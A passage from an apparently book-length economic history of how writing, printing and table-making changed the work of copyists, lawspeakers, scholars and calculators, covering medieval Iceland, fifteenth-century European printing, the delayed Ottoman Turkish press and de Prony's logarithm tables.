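Thamus is talking about memory as a skill that people trained. An anonymous Greek treatise quoted in *Greek Memories* (Castagnoli and Ceccarelli) calls memory the "greatest and finest discovery" for life, as if somebody had invented it. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) reply to Plato in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that writing extended memory by moving it outside the head, and they place his warning first in a long run of false alarms. But a society can store more while each member learns less by heart, so Thamus could be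 right about learners even if Kallel and El Louadi are right about the society.

Iceland fits this fairly well. Bergþórr forgot none of the law when the clerics read it out in 1118, and he kept the job he might have lost. Any loss of skill would have come later, among young people who no longer had to learn the law by listening. The skill also faded slowly, if the wider culture is a guide. As late as about 1300, the lawman Haukr Erlendsson was adding material with no known written source to a history of the settlement of Iceland, which Sigurðsson takes as a sign that people still trusted oral knowledge as much as books. Nobody measured how much law anyone could recite before or after 1118, so the decline is an inference from the falling need to recite.

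Plato's charge that writing produces only the appearance of wisdom has less support. The clerics of 1118 could pronounce laws that they may not have understood, but nobody made them lawspeakers for doing so. Finnr, the first priest known to have held the post, took office two decades later and had probably helped with the original text. English forgers come closer to what Plato feared, but they faked a right to property rather than wisdom.

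Socrates's argument that texts cannot answer questions fits these cases better than the story of Thamus. A vague charter was of little use in a *quo warranto* case because the king who had granted it was usually dead and could not explain what he had meant. The Icelanders needed a rule for when lawbooks disagreed, and lawspeakers to settle points that the books left open. This helps explain why the office of lawspeaker survived for so long after 1118, since the law was now stored in the book but people still had to do much of the judging.

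Later administrators valued writing because its words never change, which Socrates had considered a defect. Sigurðsson cites the anthropologist Jack Goody on British officials in colonial Nigeria, who wrote down the genealogies that local people used to settle disputes. Forty years later, the local people insisted that the records were wrong and that they were the better judges. Their society had changed, and the genealogies they recited had changed with it. Under the old rules, Icelandic lawspeakers could similarly let a new law lapse by leaving it out of the recital.

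## Printing, copyists and scholars in Europe, 1450–1600

Printing took over the main task of Europe's medieval copyists, who reproduced existing texts such as prayer books, law books and school grammars. The English clerks who drew up charters did different work, because each charter had its own wording. Johannes Gutenberg and his partners set up the first press with movable metal type in Mainz around 1450. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, counts 205 European cities with a press by 1500. Historians know much more about the books made in those years than about what became of the copyists.

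### How a print shop made a book

A copyist read a few words, remembered them, wrote them down and went back for more, and repeated the whole process for each copy. In a print shop, a compositor read the text once for the whole edition. He picked metal letters out of a case and lined them up in mirror image until he had enough pages to fill one side of a sheet. A corrector compared a trial sheet with the original. One pressman then inked the type while another worked the press and took off the printed sheet. History of Information's *From About 1440 -1470 the Production of Manuscript Books Increased* reproduces a 1568 woodcut by Jost Amman that shows most of these jobs, with compositors at their cases in the background and a pile of dried sheets in front. A fifteenth-century shop would have looked much the same.

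Pressmen did heavy manual work and did not need to read. The mental part of copying, reading the text and getting it right, now happened once per edition, so it cost the same for 50 copies as for 500. Suppose that setting and correcting a book costs 200 days' wages, that paper and presswork add one day's wages per copy, and that a handwritten copy costs 40 days' wages. Printing an edition of *n* copies then costs 200 + *n* days' wages, or 200/*n* + 1 per copy.

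| Copies | Cost per handwritten copy | Cost per printed copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 201 |
| 5 | 40 | 41 |
| 6 | 40 | about 34 |
| 100 | 40 | 3 |
| 500 | 40 | 1.4 |

These invented figures show why nobody would print a single copy and why each copy in a large edition could be so cheap. Printing was also riskier than copying, because the printer would have to spend 700 days' wages to make 500 copies, much of it before selling any, whereas a copyist could wait for an order.

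In a 2025 paper, *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450–1550*, the economic historian Qiyi Charlotte Zhao argues that these costs led printers to turn to shorter and simpler books for readers who were poorer and less educated than the buyers of manuscripts. A short book tied up less money and earned it back sooner, and a printer with hundreds of copies to sell needed customers beyond the rich and learned.

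Printers also had good reason to avoid each other's titles, because two printers who published the same text each paid the full cost of setting the type and had to share the buyers. *The Economic Origins of Modern Science* (Dittmar, 2019) describes how the first Italian printers rushed to publish the classical and literary works that humanist scholars admired. By 1472 they had produced far more than they could sell and began to look for other things to print.

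If Zhao is right, many early printed books were works that nobody would have paid a copyist to write out. The number of printed books would therefore overstate how much work copyists lost, and the number of handwritten books would be a better measure.

### The fall in hand copying

Paul Needham, a historian of early printing, worked from catalogues of about 10,400 fifteenth-century manuscripts that their scribes had dated. History of Information quotes his counts for each five-year period.

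| Years | Dated manuscripts | Share of the 1466–70 peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1426–30 | 361 | 35% |
| 1431–35 | 448 | 43% |
| 1436–40 | 583 | 56% |
| 1441–45 | 589 | 57% |
| 1446–50 | 688 | 66% |
| 1451–55 | 822 | 79% |
| 1456–60 | 949 | 92% |
| 1461–65 | 1,001 | 97% |
| 1466–70 | 1,035 | 100% |
| 1471–75 | 800 | 77% |
| 1476–80 | 531 | 51% |
| 1481–85 | 389 | 38% |
| 1486–90 | 309 | 30% |

Hand copying kept growing for about twenty years after Gutenberg set up his press, then fell by 70 per cent over the next twenty. Even so, the manuscript count for the late 1480s is not far below the count for the late 1420s, before most of the growth.

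The delay came mainly because printers took a long time to produce enough books to matter. Needham puts their surviving output from the early 1450s to 1469 at 325 to 350 editions, or about twenty a year. They issued more than 400 in 1470–71 and nearly 800 in 1472–73. The methods for mixing the metal and casting the type were trade secrets, and most master printers were Germans who had learned from Gutenberg's circle or from its former apprentices. The first press in Rome opened only in 1467, and the first in Venice in 1469.

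Meanwhile, people wanted more books of every kind. Papermaking had spread, which made books cheaper for anyone who would accept paper instead of parchment, and reformed monasteries in Austria and southern Germany were copying more. Needham thinks these causes explain only part of the rise. Growing demand probably drew people into both copying and printing, so the copying boom of the 1450s and 1460s does not show that printing was good for copyists.

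Printing rose in the 1470s as hand copying fell, and Needham regards this as unusually strong evidence that printing caused the decline. This seems right, since the manuscripts come from many regions and it is hard to think of anything else that would have halved hand copying across Europe in ten years.

The effect of the fall on people's livelihoods is less clear. The counts cover only surviving manuscripts that carry a date, and a thick Bible counts the same as a thin grammar. If owners threw out old manuscripts once they had a printed copy, the true peak was higher than the table shows.

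Needham notes that more and more people were writing out books for their own use, and many of these people were not copyists by trade. About 250 fifteenth-century manuscripts of the Latin-German dictionary *Vocabularius Ex quo* survive, and many end with a note by a student in Basel, Ulm or some other town. Printers produced nearly four dozen editions of the same dictionary before the century ended. A student who could buy a printed copy avoided the long job of writing one out and lost no income.

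As a rough calculation, if paid copyists worked for thirty years and nobody entered the trade after 1470, about a third of them would have retired by 1480. Over the same ten years, the count of manuscripts fell by almost half, from 1,035 to 531. If paid copying fell as fast as copying in general, some copyists in mid-career had less work or none. But if students gave up copying faster than customers stopped ordering manuscripts, retirements could account for most of the decline among professionals. We can't tell from the counts which of these happened.

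### What copyists did next

Historians have no equivalent of the American census for tracing copyists from one decade to the next, so they have to rely on examples. Some copyists became printers. Peter Schoeffer was copying manuscripts in Paris in 1449, then worked for Gutenberg in Mainz and later ran one of the most successful early presses.

Other people with a copyist's skills found work finishing printed books. Early printers often left gaps for coloured initials and headings, which somebody had to add by hand in every copy. Dittmar's 2011 article lists illuminators, who painted such decoration, among the trades that a press attracted to a city. In music, Navarrete notes that fifteenth-century printers of church books often printed only the red lines of the stave and left people to write in the notes. Melodies differed from place to place, so a book without notes could sell more widely,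 and was also cheaper to print. This handwork grew with the number of printed copies, but lasted only until printers learned to do it on the press.

Scribes could also teach handwriting, since merchants and officials who bought printed books still had letters and accounts to write. Ludovico degli Arrighi, a scribe in the pope's chancery, published a printed handwriting manual in 1522 and later opened his own press in Rome. Rich customers continued to order manuscripts on parchment. Clerks and notaries had the most secure work, because people needed only one or two copies of a will or contract, and writing these by hand was far cheaper than printing them.

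Skilled copyists probably adapted to printing more easily. Dittmar (2019) mentions price lists in which a scribe offered several styles of handwriting, each at its own rate. A scribe with that range could move into teaching or luxury work more easily than one who had made a living copying cheap schoolbooks.

In a column for the economics site VoxEU, Dittmar states that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist printing and that existing guild rules did not cover it. His sources include the historian Uwe Neddermeyer's article *Why were there no riots of the scribes?* People often say that copyists fought the press, and they tell the same story about Ottoman scribes. Theodore De Vinne, an American printer who wrote a history of the invention of printing in the nineteenth century, did report that copyists at Genoa had complained.

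If De Vinne was right about Genoa, Dittmar's statement is too sweeping when taken literally. But one complaint shows only that some copyists in one city saw a threat, and printers could hardly have opened presses in 205 cities within fifty years if copyists had resisted effectively. Needham's counts suggest why there was so little protest. Orders for manuscripts were probably still growing when the first presses opened, and many of the people who later stopped copying were glad to stop.

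### Cheaper books and more readers

For his 2019 paper, Dittmar collected prices from more than 1,600 book sales between 1460 and 1625. About half of the prices come from Hernando Colón, a son of Christopher Columbus, who bought books in 41 cities and noted what he had paid and the local exchange rate. For example, he recorded paying 8 negmit for a book in Antwerp on 29 July 1531, when a gold ducat was worth 320 negmit. The book therefore cost a fortieth of a ducat.

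According to Dittmar, 200 printed pages cost a labourer nearly 100 days' wages in the 1460s and less than one day's by 1600. This hundredfold fall is best treated with caution, because his statistical estimates are more modest. He finds that prices fell by 2.4 per cent a year, which over 140 years would reduce them to about a thirtieth of their starting level. After allowing for changes in format, illustration and subject, he puts the fall at 1.7 per cent a year, which would reduce them to about an eleventh.

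Earlier estimates of the fall in book prices were smaller still. Jan Luiten van Zanden, cited in Dittmar's 2011 article, found that Dutch prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500 and then declined slowly, to about a sixth of the original level by 1800. Gregory Clark found that English prices fell 75 per cent by 1530 and changed little afterwards. Van Zanden inferred prices from the cost of materials and labour, and Clark used valuations of dead people's property, so Dittmar's records of actual sales are probably the better evidence.

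The cost of a manuscript provides another check on these figures. Payment for the writing was typically two-thirds of that cost, so eliminating it could by itself have cut the price by at most two-thirds. Any larger fall must also have had other causes, such as cheaper materials or competition among printers. Copyists had already tried to save labour by writing faster, but their handwriting became so hard to read that buyers lost much of the benefit.

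Cheaper books brought in many new buyers, but this did not help copyists, because however much demand grew, the extra copies were printed rather than written by hand. The new mental work was in editing, correcting, translating and selling books, and in teaching from them. Most buyers were townspeople such as merchants, lawyers, officials, doctors and teachers. Manuals like the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, the first known printed book on mathematics, taught merchants the sums that trade required. Some manuals also had tables for working out interest and tariffs, which left their users a little less calculating to do.

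Thomas Platter, born in 1499, described what study was like without printed books. At one school nine teachers lectured at once in the same room, and since no pupil had a printed text, the teachers had to dictate every passage before explaining it. Platter began proper schooling at eighteen, worked as a ropemaker in Zurich to pay for books, and taught himself Greek and Hebrew. He eventually became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer. His career shows how much printing could help a newcomer, though probably few others were as determined or as lucky.

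City populations offer broader but less direct evidence of new work. Dittmar's 2011 article compares cities that had a press by 1500 with similar cities that did not. The two groups had grown at about the same rate in the previous century, but from 1500 to 1600 the printing cities grew about 21 per cent more. Since printers may have chosen places with good prospects, Dittmar also used distance from Mainz to predict which cities would get a press early. Distance should have had no other effect on growth, so printing would account for any extra growth in cities nearer Mainz. This method gave an estimate of about 60 per cent.

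Zhao criticises the method in *Rethinking "Distance From"* (2023), and published a fuller version in August 2026. She argues that distance did not determine access to ideas or technology even in this period, and that distance measures often produce results that look statistically significant when there is no real effect. However, Dittmar got no significant result when he replaced Mainz with Venice, Amsterdam, London or Wittenberg, which supports his method. The smaller estimate of 21 per cent does not depend on distance, so it is safer to use. We can learn little about mental work from either estimate, because a growing city also needs porters and bakers. Most of the extra growth was in ports, which suggests that printing mainly helped trade.

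### Professors' pay

Dittmar (2019) argues that printing raised the pay of university professors, especially in the sciences. Italian governments funded the universities and kept payrolls, and Dittmar collected the surviving payrolls from Bologna, Florence, Padua, Pavia, Perugia, Pisa and Rome between 1400 and 1599. His chart of the overall trend uses 8,357 records, each giving one professor's salary for one year. He compares the salaries with what a skilled building worker would have earned in 250 days.

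| Years | Lower-paid professor (25th percentile) | Median professor | Highly paid professor (90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400–24 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 3.52 |
| 1425–49 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 4.88 |
| 1450–74 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 4.95 |
| 1475–99 | 0.60 | 1.36 | 7.38 |
| 1500–24 | 1.00 | 1.74 | 7.99 |
| 1525–49 | 0.92 | 2.07 | 8.08 |
| 1550–74 | 0.93 | 1.76 | 7.63 |
| 1575–99 | 1.29 | 2.29 | 7.79 |

The median professor earned about as much as a skilled worker before 1475 and roughly twice as much in the sixteenth century. Lower-paid professors also gained, but later. Bank clerks, who also read and calculated for a living, saw no such rise and earned between 0.7 and 1.02 times a skilled worker's wage in every period for which Dittmar has figures.

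Dittmar counts mathematics, astronomy, botany, natural philosophy and all branches of medicine as science. Before 1475, professors of these subjects earned on average 2.07 times a skilled worker's wage, and other professors earned 1.76 times. Afterwards, science professors averaged 3.90 times and the others 2.91. Dittmar finds that among colleagues at the same university in the same quarter-century, science professors' pay rose by about 30 per cent relative to the others' after 1475, with no clear change before then. The share of courses on scientific subjects also rose, after falling slightly earlier in the century.

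Dittmar argues that printing affected scholars through their reputations. Authors seldom made much money from their books because other printers copied them freely, but a printed book could make a scholar famous, and universities and rulers competed for famous scholars. In 1610 Galileo rushed his telescope discoveries into print in case someone else announced them first, and the same year he left his chair at Padua to become court mathematician in Florence. Italian professors' salaries rose by more than 60 per cent when they published another scientific or mathematical work, and salaries at three German-speaking universities rose by 22 per cent. But most professors never published anything, and the Italian payrolls are often vague about names, so Dittmar advises caution in treating these figures as the effect of publishing.

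The timing partly supports him. Median pay had been flat for 75 years and began to rise soon after presses opened in Italy, before Columbus reached America and well before the Reformation. Humanist subjects such as rhetoric and Greek had been gaining in pay before printing and lost ground afterwards, so the shift towards science did not simply continue an old trend. In Germany, too, more graduates went into scientific careers from the later fifteenth century, though they remained about one in a hundred.

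However, Dittmar can't compare universities with and without printing nearby, because presses reached Rome, Florence, Bologna and Padua within about five years of one another. Anything else that changed in Italy in the 1470s could have produced the same pattern. The records for Florence also stop in 1463, before printing arrived, and the university later moved to Pisa, so part of the rise in the overall median may come from a change in which universities have records. That problem does not affect the comparison between science professors and their colleagues at the same university.

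Printing explains pay within the arts faculties less well. Science professors there earned about the same as their colleagues until the early 1500s, a generation after the first presses, and then pulled far ahead. By then France had invaded Italy, and rulers wanted mathematicians who understood artillery and fortifications. The historian Paul David has suggested that such wars raised demand for mathematics, and they could explain the delay better than printing does. Printing probably did help raise professors' pay, but Dittmar's evidence does not show by how much.

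The paper is also unfinished. Dittmar labelled it "Version 0.1 – Preliminary" in July 2019, and no later version seems to have appeared. The number of salaries in the draft is 8,357 in the chart, 7,775 in the description of the data and 7,015 in the main tables. CORDIS, the European Union's website for research results, has a report on his project that repeats the conclusion about science but adds no figures.

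### Who decided what to print

A customer who ordered a manuscript chose the text and usually the quality of the writing. Printers chose texts before they knew who would buy them, so they had to guess what would sell. Compositors and pressmen had no say in the choice. Buyers wanted many religious books, which make up a large proportion of both manuscripts and early printed books, according to Hugh-Jones and Tvede (2022), *Technology of Cultural Transmission I*. Even in the late sixteenth century, only about 3 per cent of printed books were scientific.

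Authors had little control once a book was published. A witness told the Venetian authorities in 1496 that rival printers stole proofs from a competitor's pressmen and hurried out their own edition first. Some cities granted a "privilege", an exclusive right to print a given work, but it had no force elsewhere. A few writers in Venice managed to live from sales of their books, but only in the later sixteenth century.

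Competition also affected what printers chose to print, because a printer with rivals had more reason to look for something new to sell. *New media and competition*, by Dittmar and Seabold, studies printers in European cities between 1454 and 1600. In an article for LSE's business blog, they report that book prices fell by 25 per cent when one more printing firm entered a city. They also classified religious books as more Protestant or more Catholic by the wording of their titles, which were often long enough to summarise the argument. Cities where several printers were already competing when Martin Luther published his criticisms of the Church in 1517 went on to produce more Protestant books.

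Cities with several printers may also have differed in other ways, such as having more curious readers. Dittmar and Seabold therefore studied what happened when a printer died (*New media, competition and growth*, 2015). The dead printer's firm usually shrank, but new firms moved in, and the city ended up with more competition and more books. Since the deaths came more or less by chance, the changes in competition they caused were unrelated to local taste. Dittmar and Seabold found the same link between competition and content in these cases, which makes their argument much stronger.

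Zhao argues instead that the cost of setting type led printers to specialise in different books and trade them widely, so they seldom competed directly with their neighbours. Evidence in Dittmar's 2011 article supports both views. Contracts between printers in Lyon and Poitiers, about 360 kilometres apart, allowed for transport to add 20 per cent to the price, which would not stop a buyer who really wanted a book. But sending 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain cost as much as a skilled craftsman earned in 30 days, or nearly a day and a half's pay per book. Pamphlets and other short pieces travelled least, and when a Wittenberg pamphlet was in demand in Strasbourg, a local printer was more likely to reprint it than to import it. So Zhao may well be right about large books, and Dittmar and Seabold about the cheap religious printing on which the Reformation depended.

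Rulers and churches interfered little with printing at first but more as the sixteenth century went on. The English Crown gave the Stationers' Company of London control over most printing in 1557. Two years later Pope Paul IV issued an index of forbidden books for the whole Catholic Church, and some Catholic states restricted scientific works as well as religious ones. These controls worked unevenly because Europe had many governments, so a printer in one city could often publish what the authorities in another had banned.

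## The late start of printing in Ottoman Turkish

Jewish refugees from Spain printed a book in Istanbul, the Ottoman capital, within fifty years of Gutenberg's first press. But nobody opened a press there for Ottoman Turkish, the language of government, until 1727. European travellers blamed the copyists, among others, for the delay. If the travellers were right, this would be a rare case of workers delaying the use of a machine for more than two centuries.

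### Presses in many scripts

Muslims in the empire wrote Turkish in Arabic script, while Jews, Armenians and Greeks each had their own script. Most of these dates come from *The Müteferrika Press* (Sabev, 2025) and *Reconsidering the Role of Ulema and Scribal Actors in the Ottoman Transition* (Başaran, 2023).

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1493 | David and Samuel ben Nahmias print a code of Jewish law in Istanbul |
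| 1567 | Abgar of Tokat, who had learned printing in Venice, opens an Armenian press |
| 1627 | The monk Nicodemus Metaxas opens a Greek press; the sultan's infantry destroy it the next January after Jesuits complain |
| 1727 | Sultan Ahmed III licenses İbrahim Müteferrika and Said Efendi to print in Turkish |
| 1797 | The state opens its own press at the military engineering school |
| 1802 | The government allows presses to print Islamic religious books |
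| 1831 | Lithography, or printing from a flat stone, reaches Istanbul |
| 1857 | A new law lets private people open presses |

Müteferrika was a convert to Islam from Transylvania who held a post at court. He printed 12,500 copies of 17 works between 1729 and 1742, according to İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*. Ottoman printers added only 16 more books in Turkish by 1800. Mass printing came later still. In *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010) count 278 books from the decade after 1831 and 394 from the next.

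### The alleged bans

Many histories report that Sultan Bayezid II forbade printing in the 1480s on pain of death and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515, but no historian has found either decree. Sabev finds the claim in the work of André Thevet, a French priest who visited the empire in 1549. Thevet dates the first decree to 1483, though later writers often give 1485.

In 1911, one historian wrote about Bayezid's decree as if it were genuine. Five years later, another objected that the first historian could not have seen it, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (Schwartz, 2017) traces the story from early modern Europe to nineteenth-century Ottomans and then to modern historians. A 2023 Marginal Revolution blog post about her article, *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?*, quotes her view that European scholars were looking for a way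 to express their sense of Ottoman inadequacy.

The absence of Bayezid's supposed 1483 decree from the archives is weak evidence against it, because a real decree from that year would be missing too. The Hebrew press is better evidence, because it opened in 1493, during Bayezid's reign and ten years after he had supposedly threatened to execute anyone who printed books. In 1588 Sultan Murad III also ordered officials to protect two European merchants after local Muslims had seized their printed books in Arabic and Persian.

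A narrower restriction is more plausible. Sabev cites the historian John-Paul Ghobrial's suggestion that the stories grew out of limits on non-Muslims printing in Arabic script. The French naturalist Pierre Belon, who was in Istanbul in the late 1540s, wrote that Jewish printers could not use Arabic type. In 1634 Jacob Roman, a Jewish book collector, planned a book in Hebrew, Arabic and Latin but expected to set the Arabic in Hebrew letters, "because the Turks do not want it". Such a rule would have kept the empire's only experienced printers from serving Muslim readers but would not have stopped a Muslim from printing.

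Müteferrika's own career is the best evidence of whether Muslims were banned from printing. By his own account, he had been printing for eight years when he applied for support in about 1727. He had made a woodblock for a map of the Sea of Marmara in 1719–20, and a few years later he wrote on a printed map of the Black Sea that it had appeared "despite its opponents". He was not punished for any of this. However, he dedicated his first two maps to the grand vizier, the sultan's chief minister, so he may have had protection that other printers would have lacked.

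### How strong were the copyists?

The English writer Paul Rycaut claimed in 1668 that the Ottomans forbade printing because learning would endanger their tyranny and because many scribes lived by copying. Count Marsigli, who first visited Constantinople in 1679, denied that printing was prohibited and gave only the scribes' livelihood as the reason for its absence. Giovanni Battista Donado, Venice's envoy in the early 1680s, rejected that explanation and said the Turks feared that dealings with Christians would profane their texts. The three men knew the city at about the same time, so their disagreement suggests that they were repeating opinions they had heard.

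The evidence of opposition is stronger for the 1720s. César de Saussure, who knew Müteferrika, wrote in 1732 that calligraphers had complained to the grand vizier and almost rioted when he refused to stop the press. People often add that the calligraphers marched through Istanbul with their pens in a coffin. Titleman, in *Mobility, Change, and A Shared History*, cites this mock funeral to counter Schwartz's doubts about scribal opposition, but Sabev points out that the claim is undocumented. The historian Erhan Afyoncu has recently found an official order that does record objections, from two men named Selim Efendi and İlmi Efendi. In reply, the sultan ruled that it was not appropriate to reproduce verses of the Qur'an in books, an answer about the sacred text rather than wages.

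İstanbul Tarihi repeats an estimate of 80,000 scribes in the eighteenth-century empire, 6,000 of them in Istanbul. The same article describes a revolt by 6,000 scribes and illustrators in Paris, and rejects a claim that 6,000 copyists joined the Istanbul rebellion of 1730. Başaran mentions a rumour among European travellers that 6,000 unhappy copyists had gathered to destroy the press. The figure of 6,000 probably doesn't come from a count, since the same round number appears in so many different stories.

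Even if the estimate of 6,000 copyists were correct, Müteferrika's press could not have ruined so many people. If each copyist finished ten books a year, they would have produced 60,000 a year. The press averaged about 900 copies a year, 1.5 per cent of that, and not all of them sold. Copyists may still have feared what later presses would do.

### Scholars and their authority

Islamic scholars, the ulema, taught in person. Students had to read a text aloud and show that they understood it before they could pass it on with their teacher's authority. Many historians have argued that printed books threatened this system because people could learn from them without a teacher.

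The scholars supported the press in 1727, which does not fit simple hostility to printing. The grand mufti, the empire's highest religious official, issued a legal opinion in favour of the press, sixteen senior scholars wrote endorsements, and four religious scholars became its proofreaders. After Müteferrika died, two former judges took over the press. However, the grand mufti owed his post to the grand vizier, and European newspapers reported that the vizier had threatened to dismiss him. Sabev thinks the scholars probably supported the press on condition that it printed no religious books.

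### A model of rulers and legitimacy

Coşgel and colleagues, who are economists, want to explain why the same sultans who adopted firearms within decades did not adopt printing. In their model a ruler lives on taxes, and people pay more readily when those they respect support the ruler. Scholars and local notables provide support through loyalty, and soldiers through force. The argument has four steps:

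1. A new tool makes society richer. The number θ measures how fully the ruler lets people use it, from 1 (not at all) up to a maximum, θ*. Total income is proportional to θ.
2. The tool also changes the share of income that the ruler can collect. This share is proportional to *e*^(γθ), where *e* is about 2.718. The number γ is positive if the tool strengthens the ruler's supporters and negative if it weakens them.
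3. The ruler's revenue is income times share, so it is proportional to θ*e*^(γθ). It rises with θ as long as 1 + γθ is positive.
4. A ruler who wants the most revenue therefore allows the tool freely if γ is above −1/θ*. If γ lies between −1 and −1/θ*, the ruler stops at θ = −1/γ. If γ is below −1, the ruler suppresses the tool.

Suppose a tool could triple income, so θ* is 3. The table compares the ruler's revenue with what it would be if nobody used the tool.

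| γ | Revenue at θ = 2 | Revenue at θ = 3 | Ruler's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 1.64 times | 2.01 times | Allow it freely |
| −0.5 | 1.21 times | 1.10 times | Stop at θ = 2 |
| −1.5 | 0.45 times | 0.15 times | Suppress it |

In the last row society could be three times as rich, but the ruler would collect only 15 per cent as much.

Coşgel and colleagues argue that printing in Arabic script would have made taxes much harder for sultans to collect, because sultans relied on scholars whose standing came from teaching in person. Firearms made taxes easier to collect, since they helped soldiers enforce payment. European rulers depended less on the Church by 1450, and a printer whom one ruler banned could move to a neighbouring state. The model also accounts for how hard a ban is to enforce. Banning a script takes less work than checking every title, which would explain why sultans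 left Hebrew and Armenian presses alone. By the eighteenth century corruption and inherited posts had damaged the scholars' reputation, and sultans relied more on local notables to collect taxes, so printing threatened their revenue less.

The model would have nothing to explain if no sultan restricted printing by Muslims. Coşgel and colleagues concede that Bayezid's decree is doubtful, but they infer a severe restriction from the licence of 1727, in which the sultan promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride". They also point out that the Arabic-script books in the empire before the eighteenth century were handwritten or imported. Neither argument is strong. Ottoman officials wrote in a flowery style, so the phrase may not refer to a ban, and the lack of locally printed books could also mean that nobody had tried to print them.

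The sixteen endorsements also fit the model poorly, since a sultan who no longer needed scholars would hardly have collected so many of their opinions. The model can still explain the licence as a case in which the ruler stops partway, but then the scholars' support must still have been valuable in 1727, and their decline explains less about why the licence was granted.

Another test would compare the Ottomans with Muslim rulers who depended less on religious scholars. If those rulers were just as slow to allow printing, the model would be much less convincing. Iran would be worth studying, since printing in Arabic type for Muslims began there only in 1817–18.

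The most serious weakness is that nobody has measured γ, so a historian can choose a value after the event to fit a ban, a partial licence or complete freedom. A record of a sultan refusing a request to print because printing would weaken the scholars would support the explanation. The nearest thing is a 1747 report by Baron Joseph von Petrasch, who had heard that a plan for a press under Mehmed IV (sultan from 1648 to 1687) failed because scribes and scholars opposed it. Müteferrika instead attributed earlier failures to a lack of people who knew how to print. No official document confirms either account.

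### Buyers and type

Other historians doubt that many people wanted printed books. İstanbul Tarihi argues that few people could read and that students already had the books they needed. Shafir (2024), in *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, shows that handwritten pamphlets could travel far without a press. A Damascus scholar's works reached Sarajevo and Baghdad this way. As in Europe, students and scholars made many copies for themselves.

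Sales of imported books support this view. The Medici press in Rome printed Avicenna's *Canon of Medicine* in Arabic in 1593. The French scholar Antoine Galland, who was in Istanbul in the 1670s, saw a copy sit unsold at a bookseller's for a long time, although it cost much less than a manuscript. In the eighteenth century, 810 copies were still in storage in Florence, along with 1,967 copies of a commentary on Euclid and 1,129 of a geography. A ban did not cause these poor sales, but readers had good reason to distrust European editions, which were often full of errors.

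Arabic type was also hard to make well, because the shapes of the letters depend on how they join. The historian Titus Nemeth, cited by Titleman, suggests that this difficulty kept a market from developing. Coşgel and colleagues reply that Europeans had printed in Arabic since the early sixteenth century, and that printing would have made Ottoman society richer even with few readers. But long-term gains to society do not cover a printer's expenses, and those who revived the Turkish press in the 1780s lost money on their first books.

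Some books were in demand. In the early seventeenth century the Italian traveller Pietro Della Valle found no more than four copies for sale of the Arabic dictionary that Müteferrika later chose as his first book. The press's poor sales after 1727 are also an imperfect measure of demand, because it could not print the religious books that people most wanted.

Weak demand and a lack of skilled printers probably explain most of the delay. No one has shown that copyists defeated a serious attempt to print before the 1720s, so the case is poor evidence that workers can stop a tool for centuries. It is better evidence that opponents can limit what a tool is used for. Müteferrika promised in advance not to print works on religious law or theology, and the restriction lasted 75 years. Jonas Otter, a traveller who knew him in the 1730s, thought its real purpose was to leave the copyists a living.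 If he was right, the restriction preserved the best part of their market.

Skill gave workers at the press little power. Müteferrika relied on Yona Ashkenazi, a Jewish printer and typefounder in Istanbul. A legal opinion by the grand mufti, which Sabev thinks concerns this press, describes two men who supplied the money and agreed to give a third, who knew how to print, a fifth of the profits. The mufti declared the partnership void, so the books belonged to the two investors and the printer was entitled only to payment for his work.

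### Copyists in the nineteenth century

When printing spread, many people with a scribe's training found work in it. Başaran shows that scholars prepared texts and corrected proofs at the state press, and that calligraphers drew the models for new type. Some calligraphers taught in the new state schools or wrote the lettering for banknotes. Mehmed Esad Efendi, a scholar and the son of the head of the booksellers' guild, ran the press from 1831 to 1837. He objected to the foreigners who worked there but not to the machines.

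Lithography gave calligraphers more work because it reproduced handwriting. A calligrapher wrote out the text once on special paper, and the printer transferred it to the stone. Başaran concludes that the calligraphers' old fear of losing their jobs was largely unfounded and notes that people still copied and sold manuscripts in the twentieth century.

This is too optimistic for ordinary copyists. A lithographic copy cost about a tenth as much as a handwritten one, largely because one person's writing served the whole edition. If an edition had 500 copies, the number of books would have had to grow 500-fold to give copyists as much work as before. Başaran identifies calligraphers from the notes they signed at the end of printed books and follows scholars through official appointments, so her evidence over-represents people who found work, and nobody has counted the copyists who did not.

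People who wanted to open their own print shops also needed the state's permission. In about 1850 Hafız Ahmed Efendi, a religious student who had set type at the state press, asked to open a lithographic shop because he had no income. The Supreme Council replied that private print shops were strictly forbidden, though the French lithographer Henri Cayol had received permission to open one in 1836.

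## Making mathematical tables, from de Prony's workers to calculating machines

Tables of logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, were among the most useful printed tables. To multiply 47 by 36, a person looks up their logarithms, 1.6721 and 1.5563, adds them to get 3.2284, and finds that this is the logarithm of 1,692. A good table saved thousands of astronomers, surveyors and navigators some arithmetic, but making one took an enormous amount. Between the 1790s and the 1930s, a French government office and a British one tried to make this work cheaper. The French office divided it among people, and the British office later added machines.

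### De Prony's three groups

Revolutionary France introduced the metric system in the 1790s and planned to divide the right angle into 100 parts instead of 90 degrees. Existing trigonometric tables did not fit the new units, so Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who directed the national land survey office, set out to calculate new tables. In an 1824 speech, translated as *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he recalled opening Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations* by chance at the passage on pin-making, where each worker performs one small step. He decided to manufacture logarithms the same way, dividing the work among three groups of people.

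| Group | Size, according to de Prony | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 4 or 5 | Choose the formulas and calculate a few fundamental numbers |
| Experienced calculators | 7 or 8 | Turn the formulas into numbers and write the first line of each sheet |
| Workers | 70 to 80 | Fill in the other lines by adding and subtracting |

Members of the third group needed only to know how to add, subtract and write figures legibly. Each did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day. De Prony remembered with satisfaction that some had found refuge there from the political dangers of the time. His friend Charles Dupin said some were hairdressers who had lost their customers when the Revolution changed fashions, though there may have been only two or three.

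### The method of differences

The workers could manage with so little mathematics because of the method of differences. Squares are the easiest example.

| Number | Square | First difference | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| 3 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 7 | 2 |
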